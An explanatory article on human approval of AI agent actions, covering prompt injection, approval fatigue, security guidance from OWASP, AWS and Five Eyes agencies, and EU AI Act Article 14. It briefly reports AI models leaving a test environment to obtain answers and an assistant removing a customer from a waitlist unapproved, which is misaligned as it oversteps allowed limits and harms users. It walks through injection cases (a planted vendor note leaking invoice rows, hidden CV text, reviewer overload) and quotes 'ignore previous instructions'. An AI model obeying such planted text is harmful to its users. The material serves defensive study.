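# Human confirmation of AI actions and approval fatigue

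## What an approval step is and what prompt injection does

Human confirmation of AI actions is a safeguard for software that acts on a person's behalf. Before the software sends an email, pays a bill or deletes a file, it stops and continues only if a person approves. Security advice for products built on language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) often recommends this step, partly because models make mistakes and partly because of prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the model will read it, the model treats the text as an instruction, and the software proposes an action its user never asked for. The person asked to approve the action then has to notice that it wasn't requested.

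### From a request to an action

A language model on its own can only write. It becomes an agent, which can also act, when it is connected to tools, meaning programs that can search an inbox, save a file or run a command. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They add that designers intend agents to operate without continuous human intervention. Approval steps fit poorly with that aim because they work by interrupting the agent.

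The model never runs anything itself, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on that company's Claude models. It emits a tool call, a structured request to use a particular tool, and ordinary software carries the request out. Take a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. (The case comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, who use it to compare approval screens.) The work then runs in a loop:

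1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments: open a file, say, and the file is a certain invoice.
3. The application extracts the arguments and runs the operation.
4. The application adds the result, in this case the text of the invoice, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
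5. The model replies with another tool call, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

Some turns later, the model emits a call to send a message, with the auditor's address and an attachment as arguments. An approval step sits between the second and third stages of the loop. The application holds the call, shows it to the approver (usually the user, sometimes an appointed reviewer) and runs it only if they approve. Because the application runs this check, not the model, text that has steered the model can change what the agent proposes but cannot by itself make the application skip the approval step.

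That protection covers only the calls the application asks about, and applications seldom ask about all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, lets the model read and search files without asking because those tools cannot change anything, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Web searches on Anthropic's platform run on the company's own servers and usually finish before the developer's application is notified. Both are sensible ways to save time, but these steps also bring outside text into the conversation. Hostile text therefore usually gets in without anyone's approval, and the person sees only the action that the model later proposes because of it.

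Approval screens vary in what they show. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before the call, but it leaves the design of the screen to developers. In the conventional form that Hossain and colleagues describe, the screen shows a short description of the next step and nothing about the steps before it. It also omits the user's original restriction, "summary totals only", so the approver has to remember it.

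### Text that the model takes for an instruction

Suppose now that the invoices come with a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. The agent reads the note and follows the instructions, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asking to send it to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool, the recipient is correct, and the file name is ordinary. This is still an injected action, because the agent proposes it as a result of the attacker's text, and it would disclose data the user said to withhold. The approval screen does not reveal the problem because it does not show how the agent made the file. If the note had instead supplied a stranger's address, the screen would have shown that address.

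Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who controls only some of the material that the agent's tools fetch, such as emails, web pages, shared documents or comments on a software project. The attacker has no access to the developer's instructions or the user's message. The agent encounters the planted text during normal operation, which *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) includes in its definition of the attack.

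The attack works because a model processes all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the vendor's note deserve very different levels of trust, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that they all enter that sequence and pass through the same layers of the network. No hard boundary inside the model separates instructions from data. Developers can mark where the vendor's note begins and ends, but the marks are also tokens. They can also train the model to give the user's words priority over a document's. Models do learn this, but as a tendency that a well-written attack may overcome.

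An injection can therefore be present without succeeding. The model may read the planted text and carry on with the user's task, in which case there is no injected action to approve or refuse. If the model does follow the text, the agent proposes an action, which must still be executed before it does harm. Hossain and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful only when the forbidden effect has actually happened. An approval step comes between proposal and execution, after the defences inside the model have failed.

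### Why nobody expects a complete fix

Engineers may not be able to close the gap in the model, in which case approvers will still need to be vigilant. The clearest official explanation of why is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by David C, a technical director there.

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a query into a field on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. This too is a confusion of data with instructions, and for years it was very common. Parameterised queries prevent it by passing the visitor's entry separately from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret the entry as an instruction, whatever it contains. This is possible because databases treat instructions and data as different things.

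A language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. Current defences try to detect injected text, train models to prioritise instructions over data, or mark which part of the input is data. On this argument, they all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Filtering for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is the weakest defence, since an attacker can reword them in countless ways.

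David C instead compares a language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in the post's words, "inherently confusable", so whoever deploys one has to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. The argument explains why no cure is in sight but does not prove that none can exist, and David C hedges accordingly ("may never", "a good chance").

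David C's first remedies are limits enforced by ordinary software. For example, when a model processes text from an outside party, its privileges should drop to what that party would be allowed, so an agent reading strangers' emails gets no powerful tools. David C also recommends logging and monitoring. The post does not include human approval among its measures, but the same reasoning supports it. If the model cannot reliably tell the user's wishes from an attacker's, some check has to sit outside the model, and only the user knows what the user wanted. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's later advice, from August 2026, recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses, alongside technically enforced controls.

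### Where a person can come in

The same NCSC advice distinguishes between systems in which people approve actions before they occur ("human in the loop"), systems in which people monitor the activity and can intervene ("on the loop"), and systems that operate without human review. For prompt injection, it helps to make slightly finer distinctions, based on when the person looks.

Claude Code offers the form already described, in which the person approves each action, as Manual mode. In this mode, it stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network connections, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Manual mode gives the person the most chances to refuse an action, but it also requires them to answer the most prompts.

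A person can instead approve a whole plan, so that one decision replaces dozens. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the user's source files until the user accepts. How well this protects against prompt injection depends heavily on when the agent opens the vendor's note. If it opens the note while planning, the planted step may appear in the plan, where the user can remove it. If it opens the note afterwards, the user has already approved a plan that didn't contain the planted step. It therefore also matters whether the user, on accepting the plan, chooses to keep approving edits one by one.

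In watching with the power to stop, a person follows the agent's activity and halts it when something looks wrong. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse an agent's records in near real time and to "pull the plug" at once, which may involve cutting network access as well as stopping the program. This suits long tasks that go wrong gradually. It doesn't suit instant actions such as sending an email, because by the time the watcher sees the invoice rows going out, it is too late to stop them.

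Reviewing an action afterwards works when the person can undo it. Programmers commonly let an agent edit files freely and inspect the changes later, because version control software keeps the earlier state of every file they have committed. Nobody can undo an email that has reached the auditor's inbox. High-impact actions are costly or hard to undo, so they are the usual candidates for approval in advance.

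Products mix these forms, and some act without asking the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four asked the user for decisions at least sometimes. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operated a remote browser and didn't let users approve or deny its actions. Claude Code has since changed its default from Manual mode to auto mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, though users can still set rules that force a prompt for certain kinds of action.

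### Why a person might say yes

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, defends that change partly on the ground that manual review can become habitual. The company also points out that uninterrupted agents get more work done, so it has more than one motive for removing prompts. The worry about habit is older than agents, and research on it distinguishes several things that are easy to confuse.

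Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Some of this may be deliberate, since someone who has read fifty harmless requests may reasonably decide to skim the next. Michael and Roesner warn that people overwhelmed by prompts may also grant broader permissions than they should, and so give up later chances to refuse.

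Habituation, a narrower concept, is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The approver looks at the confirmation box and clicks while hardly taking it in, without ever deciding to be careless.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. It does not depend on repetition, so it can affect even the first prompt of the day, if the approver assumes that an agent which reconciled the invoices correctly must also have attached the right file. Fatigue, habituation and automation bias call for different remedies. Fewer prompts should relieve the first two but would do little for misplaced trust in the agent. Even an alert and sceptical user, affected by none of the three, could approve report.csv because they could not see what the file contained.

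How well people screen injected actions has to be measured, and this takes two rates. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate proposals that the approver refuses. Hossain and colleagues report both because an approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless. Since attacks are rare in ordinary use, even a low false refusal rate can block many legitimate proposals for each attack. If an agent makes 200 legitimate proposals for every injected one, an approver with a false refusal rate of 5 per cent blocks ten legitimate proposals per attack, whether or not the approver catches the attack.

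## What security guidance asks of human approval

How many bad actions an approver catches depends partly on which actions developers send for approval, what the screen shows, and how many requests arrive in a day. Most organizations that publish security guidance tell developers to require human approval for high-impact actions and leave the other design choices to them. Amazon's cloud division goes much further, and the security foundation OWASP treats the approver as a possible target for attackers.

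### The documents and their force

The main government text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the other countries of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing group. The Directorate has since recommended human approval again after two incidents, neither of which it attributes to prompt injection. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a test of hacking skill in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to get the answers. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

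OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on securing software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks of products built on large language models. It covers human approval under Excessive Agency, the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output become a damaging action. This entry was sixth in the 2025 edition, as *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, and is third in the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. LLM06 now refers to Unbounded Consumption, a risk about runaway costs and overload, so a contract or audit that cites "LLM06" needs to include the year.

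Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells testing tools, describes how OWASP based its ranking on a vote among practitioners and 6,639 classified incidents, with the incidents given a quarter of the weight. Excessive Agency rose because the vote and the incidents agreed on it. Prompt injection stayed first, although incident counts alone would have dropped it out of the top ten. The project's leaders think that strong defences keep successful attacks out of public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

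Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, none of these texts is law, and their wording is a poor guide to how firmly each measure is meant. The Five Eyes agencies call every measure a "recommended best practice" but phrase each one as a command, and in their conclusion they count human oversight among the "essential prerequisites". OWASP also phrases its guidance as commands. Under the Model Context Protocol, a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call, and applications "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

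ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, uses the strongest wording in its baseline security requirements for AI, which the agencies list as further reading. Where human oversight serves as a risk control, developers or operators "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. Making outputs easy for people to assess is only recommended, with a "should". In its AI Risk Management Framework, also on the agencies' reading list, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. Both documents cover AI systems of every kind, so neither specifies which of an agent's actions should wait for human approval.

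### Which actions stop, and who decides

In its 2025 entry, OWASP says developers should "require a human to approve high-impact actions before they are taken". It does not define high impact, but its examples are deleting a user's documents, posting on social media and sending email. Google's guidance for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, also calls for human approval of all high-impact operations.

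OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that needs only to summarise incoming mail, but whose developer chose a plugin that can also send it. An attacker's email tells the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP offers several remedies, to use together or separately: a plugin that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a user who reviews every draft and presses "send". The first two stop the attack even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, while the review stops it only if the user reads the draft and recognises what is wrong with it. OWASP doesn't mention this difference.

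The Five Eyes agencies are more specific. They ask for checkpoints where an error would have serious consequences, including system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress, which means data leaving the organisation's network. If an agent asks to delete logs or audit records, the system should quarantine the request until a person has reviewed it. Organisations should sort actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies say system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, with the decision "not delegated to the agentic AI system". This rule is important because an attacker who manipulated the agent through prompt injection could otherwise influence when it asks for approval.

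Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes the same reasoning further in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, its engineering guidance for customers. Suppose a developer has a second language model rate each action's risk. If that model also reads the vendor's note, the attacker can add a line describing the file as a routine public summary, and the model may rate the action as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends that ordinary rules determine the final risk rating, based on the type of action, the resource it affects, and circumstances such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. A model's opinion can be one input if the rules check it again.

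As a starting point, AWS also suggests letting actions that only read data run freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk writes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and external communications, possibly from several reviewers or through a separate channel. But nearly every step a programming agent takes is a small write, so a developer who applied this baseline literally would have somebody approve each file edit. That is close to sending every action through human review, which AWS warns in its opening line "produces rubber-stamp approvals".

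The Australian Signals Directorate's August notice to the public sets no threshold for when an action needs approval. It recommends that individuals keep a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor agent actions", particularly where the agent deals with outside services or other people. This may mean two or three prompts for someone booking a gym class, and it could mean dozens a day for someone who lets an agent handle their email. The Directorate also tells individuals to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so it may not have had such heavy users in mind.

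OWASP's examples mostly assume that the user approves actions. The Five Eyes agencies refer only to a human, and for high-stakes actions they want both that person's approval and agreement among several agents. AWS distinguishes interactive products, in which the user approves, from longer business processes with separate reviewers. The difference matters for prompt injection because a separate reviewer may be less hurried than the user but won't have heard the user's instructions, such as "summary totals only".

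### What the approver gets to see

The Five Eyes agencies' list of practices for human approval does not specify what the approver should see on screen, and neither does OWASP's 2025 entry. Under the Model Context Protocol's advice to show the tool's inputs, the approver in the invoice case would see the auditor's address and the file name report.csv.

AWS regards that as too little. It lists among its "anti-patterns", or common design mistakes, a screen with the proposed action only, without the agent's reasoning, the data sources or the possible consequences, and it warns that such a screen turns review into a formality. Its instructions are concrete:

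- Before it notifies the reviewer, the application saves the full context of the decision in durable storage.
- The reviewer opens that record in the same authenticated interface where they approve or deny, or through a link that soon expires.
- The record highlights the main factors in the decision, so that the reviewer need not read raw logs.

AWS's own products do not supply all of this automatically. One built-in feature of its agent service pauses before a chosen function and sends the function's name and parameter values to the application, which shows them to the user to approve or reject. A screen that shows only these details is the thin screen AWS warns about. The list of what reviewers need also leaves out the user's original instruction. The full record would normally include it among the prompts, but someone approving the invoice email needs it at the top.

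Showing approvers the agent's reasoning is a doubtful safeguard against prompt injection, because the agent writes that reasoning after reading the attacker's text. That text can include a plausible excuse for the instruction, such as that the auditor needs line-by-line detail this quarter. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for agents, whose ninth entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers this danger. The announcement describes "confident, polished explanations" that led human operators to approve harmful actions. It cites real incidents for some other entries but not for this one, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The entry's remedies include asking for approval, in several steps if necessary, before an agent accesses especially sensitive data or does something risky. Extra steps help only if they give the operator information that the misleading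 explanation left out.

A longer OWASP guide from the same month, *Agentic AI* (2025), recommends "AI-assisted explanation summaries" so that reviewers can decide faster. This is in tension with the warning about polished explanations. The two are compatible if the summary comes from a component that the attacker's text has not reached, but OWASP does not require this. AWS requires it for rating risk, but not for the reasoning it wants reviewers to read.

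The same guide describes an attack that no approval step would catch. An attacker plants text that makes a business assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's own. The user asks the assistant for the details, believes the answer and makes the transfer personally. The assistant only gives a false answer and proposes no action, so there is nothing to hold for approval. OWASP classifies this as human manipulation and recommends restricting the assistant's tools and its ability to show links, monitoring its behaviour, and filtering its responses for signs of tampering.

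### Overloaded reviewers

OWASP covers fatigue most fully in that guide, under the name Overwhelming Human in the Loop, and treats it as something an attacker can cause. The attacker sends many requests, adds false urgency and makes each decision complicated, until reviewers rush and approve a harmful action. The attacker may also tamper with the approval interface to hide important facts, or introduce small inconsistencies that gradually make reviewers unsure what to trust. OWASP presents these as scenarios, without measurements.

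Most of the proposed defences manage reviewers' workload. Developers should automate low-risk approvals, limit how many notifications and requests an agent can generate, put the riskiest cases first in the queue and spread the work among reviewers. OWASP also recommends that organisations log each time people overrule the AI, and flag any high-risk action that was refused and later approved in suspicious circumstances. The flag could expose an agent that keeps asking until it reaches a tired reviewer.

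The guide does not specify what happens to a request that exceeds the limit. If the application lets the action run, an attacker can use up the quota with harmless requests and then get the injected one run without approval. If the application holds the action, the attacker can at most delay legitimate work. For the related case of a reviewer who never answers, AWS recommends that the request time out and go to someone else or to a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation.

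AWS blames approval fatigue on the system's designer, saying that reviewers start to rubber-stamp because they are sent every action regardless of risk. To reduce prompts, it allows standing rules, which it calls persistent trust grants. A reviewer approves a pattern of action once, and later actions that match go ahead without a prompt. AWS says each grant should be tied to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and people should be able to audit and revoke it. Riskier operations should be ineligible or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals. Nobody should grant blanket permission for a whole type of operation, because that removes human oversight from all of it. AWS acknowledges that reviewers make their judgment when they create the grant, when the attack may not yet exist.

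The Five Eyes agencies do not mention fatigue in their practices for human approval. The closest they come is a warning elsewhere in the guidance that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability" and that long, repetitive logs are hard to oversee. The omission matters because the agencies ask for many control points, including live monitoring, mandatory approval of decision-making steps, and escalation to a person whenever the agent is uncertain. An organisation that adopted all of them without limiting the number of requests could exhaust its reviewers.

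### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

The content of an action can change after a person approves it but before it runs. For example, report.csv might hold only summary totals when the user opens it and approves the email. The injected instructions could then have the agent write the raw invoice rows into the same file before the email is sent. The recipient and file name would still match the approval, but the content wouldn't. To prevent this, an application can record a fingerprint of the exact content and arguments when the user approves, and refuse to run anything that differs.

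None of the guidance explicitly requires that the action that runs be the one the reviewer approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related problem, in which a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the outdated permission. They recommend checking authorisation for each request and requiring cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. A developer could use both to bind an approval to an action, but the agencies don't make that connection. In AWS's workflow product, the process pauses and issues a token, which the approval application returns after the reviewer decides so that the process can continue. AWS does not tell developers to check that what then runs is what the reviewer saw. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list appears to come closest. As Respan paraphrases it, a policy engine with fixed rules should check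 the intent and arguments of privileged calls again just before they run.

### Whether anyone has to test it

The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to regularly assess the strength of their safeguards, including "human-in-the-loop processes", by testing whether an agent can get around them. Such a test would catch an agent that finds an unguarded route to the mail server. It would not catch a person carelessly approving an agent's request, because the agent would have gone through the approval step.

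AWS suggests periodically reviewing approval metrics for signs of fatigue, and OWASP suggests analysing how reviewers overrule the AI. These records are easy to collect, but they can be hard to interpret. If reviewers approve 99 per cent of requests, they may have stopped reading, or 99 per cent of the requests may have been fine. The approvals alone can't settle this, because in ordinary use nobody knows which requests were injected. ETSI's "verify" could cover measuring the share of injected requests that reviewers catch, but the standard does not name such a measurement.

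| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | OWASP, Excessive Agency (2025) | OWASP, guide to agentic threats | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval? | High-impact actions, such as system resets, data leaving the network and deletion of critical records | High-impact actions | Use of tools for financial, medical or administrative functions; other high-risk actions | Low-risk writes and anything riskier |
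| Who decides that? | Designers or operators, never the agent | Not stated | Policies, partly guided by automated risk and trust scores | Fixed rules set by the developer |
| Who approves? | A person; for high stakes, also several agents in agreement | A person, usually the user | The user or a reviewer | The user, or one or more reviewers |
| What must the approver see? | Not stated | Not stated | A short explanation of the AI's decision | Action, reasoning, data sources and consequences |
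| Must the approved action be the one that runs? | Not stated for approvals; signed commands and fresh authorisation checks recommended | Not stated; other systems check each request against policy | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is fatigue mentioned? | No | No | Yes, as something attackers exploit | Yes, as a result of asking too often |
| Is there a test of the effect? | Of whether the agent can bypass approval | No | Monitoring of overrides and reversals | Periodic review of metrics |
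| How strong is the wording? | Recommended, in the form of commands | Recommended, in the form of commands | Recommended, in the form of commands | Recommended; the risk of omitting it rated "high" |

### The invoice under the weakest and the strongest wording

OWASP's single sentence from 2025 is the weakest of these requirements. A developer who follows it has to decide whether emailing an auditor counts as high-impact. If they decide it doesn't, because the auditor is a known contact and the company writes to them every month, the raw invoice rows go out with no prompt. If they decide it does, the application can meet the requirement in full by asking the user "Send report.csv to the auditor?" before sending the email. The user sees the right recipient and an ordinary file name and approves, so the attack still succeeds.

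AWS's wording gives the user a much better chance of making an informed decision. Email to an outside party is an external communication, so the stricter tier applies. Fixed rules assign the tier, so nothing in the vendor's note can lower it. The approver can see that the file draws on the raw invoices and a vendor's note, and that sending it would disclose individual rows. If nobody answers, the application normally blocks the email.

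Even so, the attack could get past an application built to AWS's specification. The approver might trust the agent's excuse about line-by-line detail, or might be a separate reviewer who doesn't know about the user's restriction. The user might have a standing rule that allows email to this auditor. AWS would prefer to exclude such a risky operation or have the user reconfirm the rule at intervals, but between confirmations the agent would send the file without a prompt.

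### Approval as one layer among several

These texts present approval as one safeguard among several, so it should not be judged alone. In the 2025 entry, it is one of eight preventive measures, most of which limit what the agent can reach. The Five Eyes agencies warn against relying on any single security mechanism and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On this reading, approval of high-impact actions is a backstop for an agent that has strayed outside its job. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of its list, Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said the aim was to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

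Layers would help with the invoices. If the application gave the agent only the summary totals for the auditor's email, the agent would have no raw rows to leak, and the approver would not need to catch them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. An approver would have had the same difficulty detecting the attack, because the payment request would have come from the usual agent in the usual form. Narrower permissions would have prevented the attacker from making the payments.

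The joint guidance's general wording is also defensible because its readers range from software vendors to operators of critical infrastructure. A rule about what to show someone approving an email would not help an engineer approving a system reset. AWS can be specific because it knows which products its customers are building with.

This explains why the agencies prescribe no particular screen, but it is a weaker explanation for why they never ask how often approvers catch a bad action. A layer that checked only the tool and the recipient would have let the invoice email through, leaving the approver as the last safeguard. The agencies could ask for a catch rate without prescribing a design, since an organisation can measure one by slipping harmless test injections into its own approval queue.

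## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the security guidance, Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. A person must be able to understand, overrule and stop such a system, but with one exception, the Article does not require anyone to approve the system's actions in advance.

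### The text of the Article

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. For example, a firm that sells CV-ranking software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Article 14 mainly binds providers.

Paragraph 1 sets the general standard that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, including by providing "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The quotations come from the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The legal requirement therefore covers what the overseer sees on screen, which the Five Eyes agencies leave open.

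Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, during both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Attacks fall mainly under Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and paragraph 2 does not mention attackers. But it still covers the risk that an attack can create to someone's rights while the deployer is using the system as intended.

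Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, for example a screen that flags doubtful cases. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person read a sample of the files. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market.

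Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
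- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

An overseer can have all the abilities listed in paragraph 4 without using any of them. The requirement is weakest for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, but paragraph 4 does not require anyone to show that awareness improves their decisions.

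The exception is in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

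### What the deployer must do

The deployer's main oversight duty, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A junior employee who isn't allowed to question the AI system's ranking lacks authority. An expert with a thousand files to check in a day arguably lacks support, but the Article sets no limit on workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

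Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. That annex covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, migration and several other fields. The classification depends on what the system is for, so an agent's autonomy or access to data does not by itself make it high-risk. The agent that reconciles invoices and emails an auditor handles confidential records, but its purpose isn't on the list,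 so Article 14 does not apply to it or, for the same reason, to most coding agents and personal assistants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to comply with Article 14, therefore limits its legal argument to high-risk agents. Under Article 2(10) of the amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), people who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

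A general-purpose agent can count as high-risk because of how it is used. For example, Annex III's list of high-risk uses covers a personnel manager asking an agent to pick the ten best job applications from a folder. Under the Act's supply-chain rules, collected in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer can become the provider, for instance by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The manager's employer could then owe the design duties of Article 14, even though it did not design the agent.

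These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. A grace period also exempts systems already on the market before the deadline, broadly until their makers significantly change the design. Providers and deployers, including recruiters' employers, must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate these systems, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes.

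### The unfinished standard

The postponement was partly meant to give Europe's standards bodies time to finish the harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out how to meet legal requirements. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform with the duties it covers. The EU cited the first one for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

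The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft when public comment in Germany closed on 7 October. The table of contents of the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the standards institute DIN, suggests that the standard will fill some gaps in the Article. It lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". Another clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Article requires only awareness of it. If that clause makes providers measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, it will come closer to requiring a catch rate than any of the security guidance does.

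The draft's general part has no separate clause on approval before each action. The measures it lists are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The draft has a clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed outputs only for remote biometric identification, for which it also has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Reading the draft costs at least €105.20.

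The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and neighbouring articles. The Commission's page on Article 14 has the relevant recitals and a summary labelled as not legally binding, but no such guidelines. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, revised its own guideline on human oversight in December 2025 for use until the harmonised standards are ready. The guideline helps providers prepare, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

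### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and ranks them with a vendor's software, which relies on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe such a pipeline in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked it out with a bank's developers and compliance staff. The system extracts the text of each CV, scores applicants against the job description and produces a shortlist. Personnel staff then make the final decision.

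One applicant, who would otherwise have ranked sixtieth, has added a sentence in white text on a white background to their CV, instructing the model to rate them as the best match. The model follows the instruction and puts them at the top of the recruiter's list of ten. The recruiter opens the CV, finds nothing odd and approves the list.

The employer has used the system for its intended purpose, so the resulting harm is one that human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise under Article 14(2). The person harmed is the applicant who should have ranked tenth but was ranked eleventh and left off the shortlist. The recruiter has no reason to look at her file, and even a careful reading of every shortlisted CV would not reveal that she is missing.

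If the applicant were plainly unqualified, a recruiter who read the CV might well notice that first place made no sense, which is the sort of anomaly paragraph 4 refers to. But an applicant who ranks sixtieth out of 400 on merit probably has a respectable CV, and the only sign of manipulation is in text that the model read and the recruiter could not see.

Detection then depends on the tools the provider supplied. The software could show the extracted text next to the original page, or compare the two and flag words that don't appear on the page. Both are ordinary programming, so a provider would struggle to argue that they are technically infeasible. Paragraph 4 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" and doesn't mention hidden text, but this is a fairly weak defense for a product built on a language model, because prompt injection has been at the top of OWASP's list for years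 and is hardly an unknown limitation.

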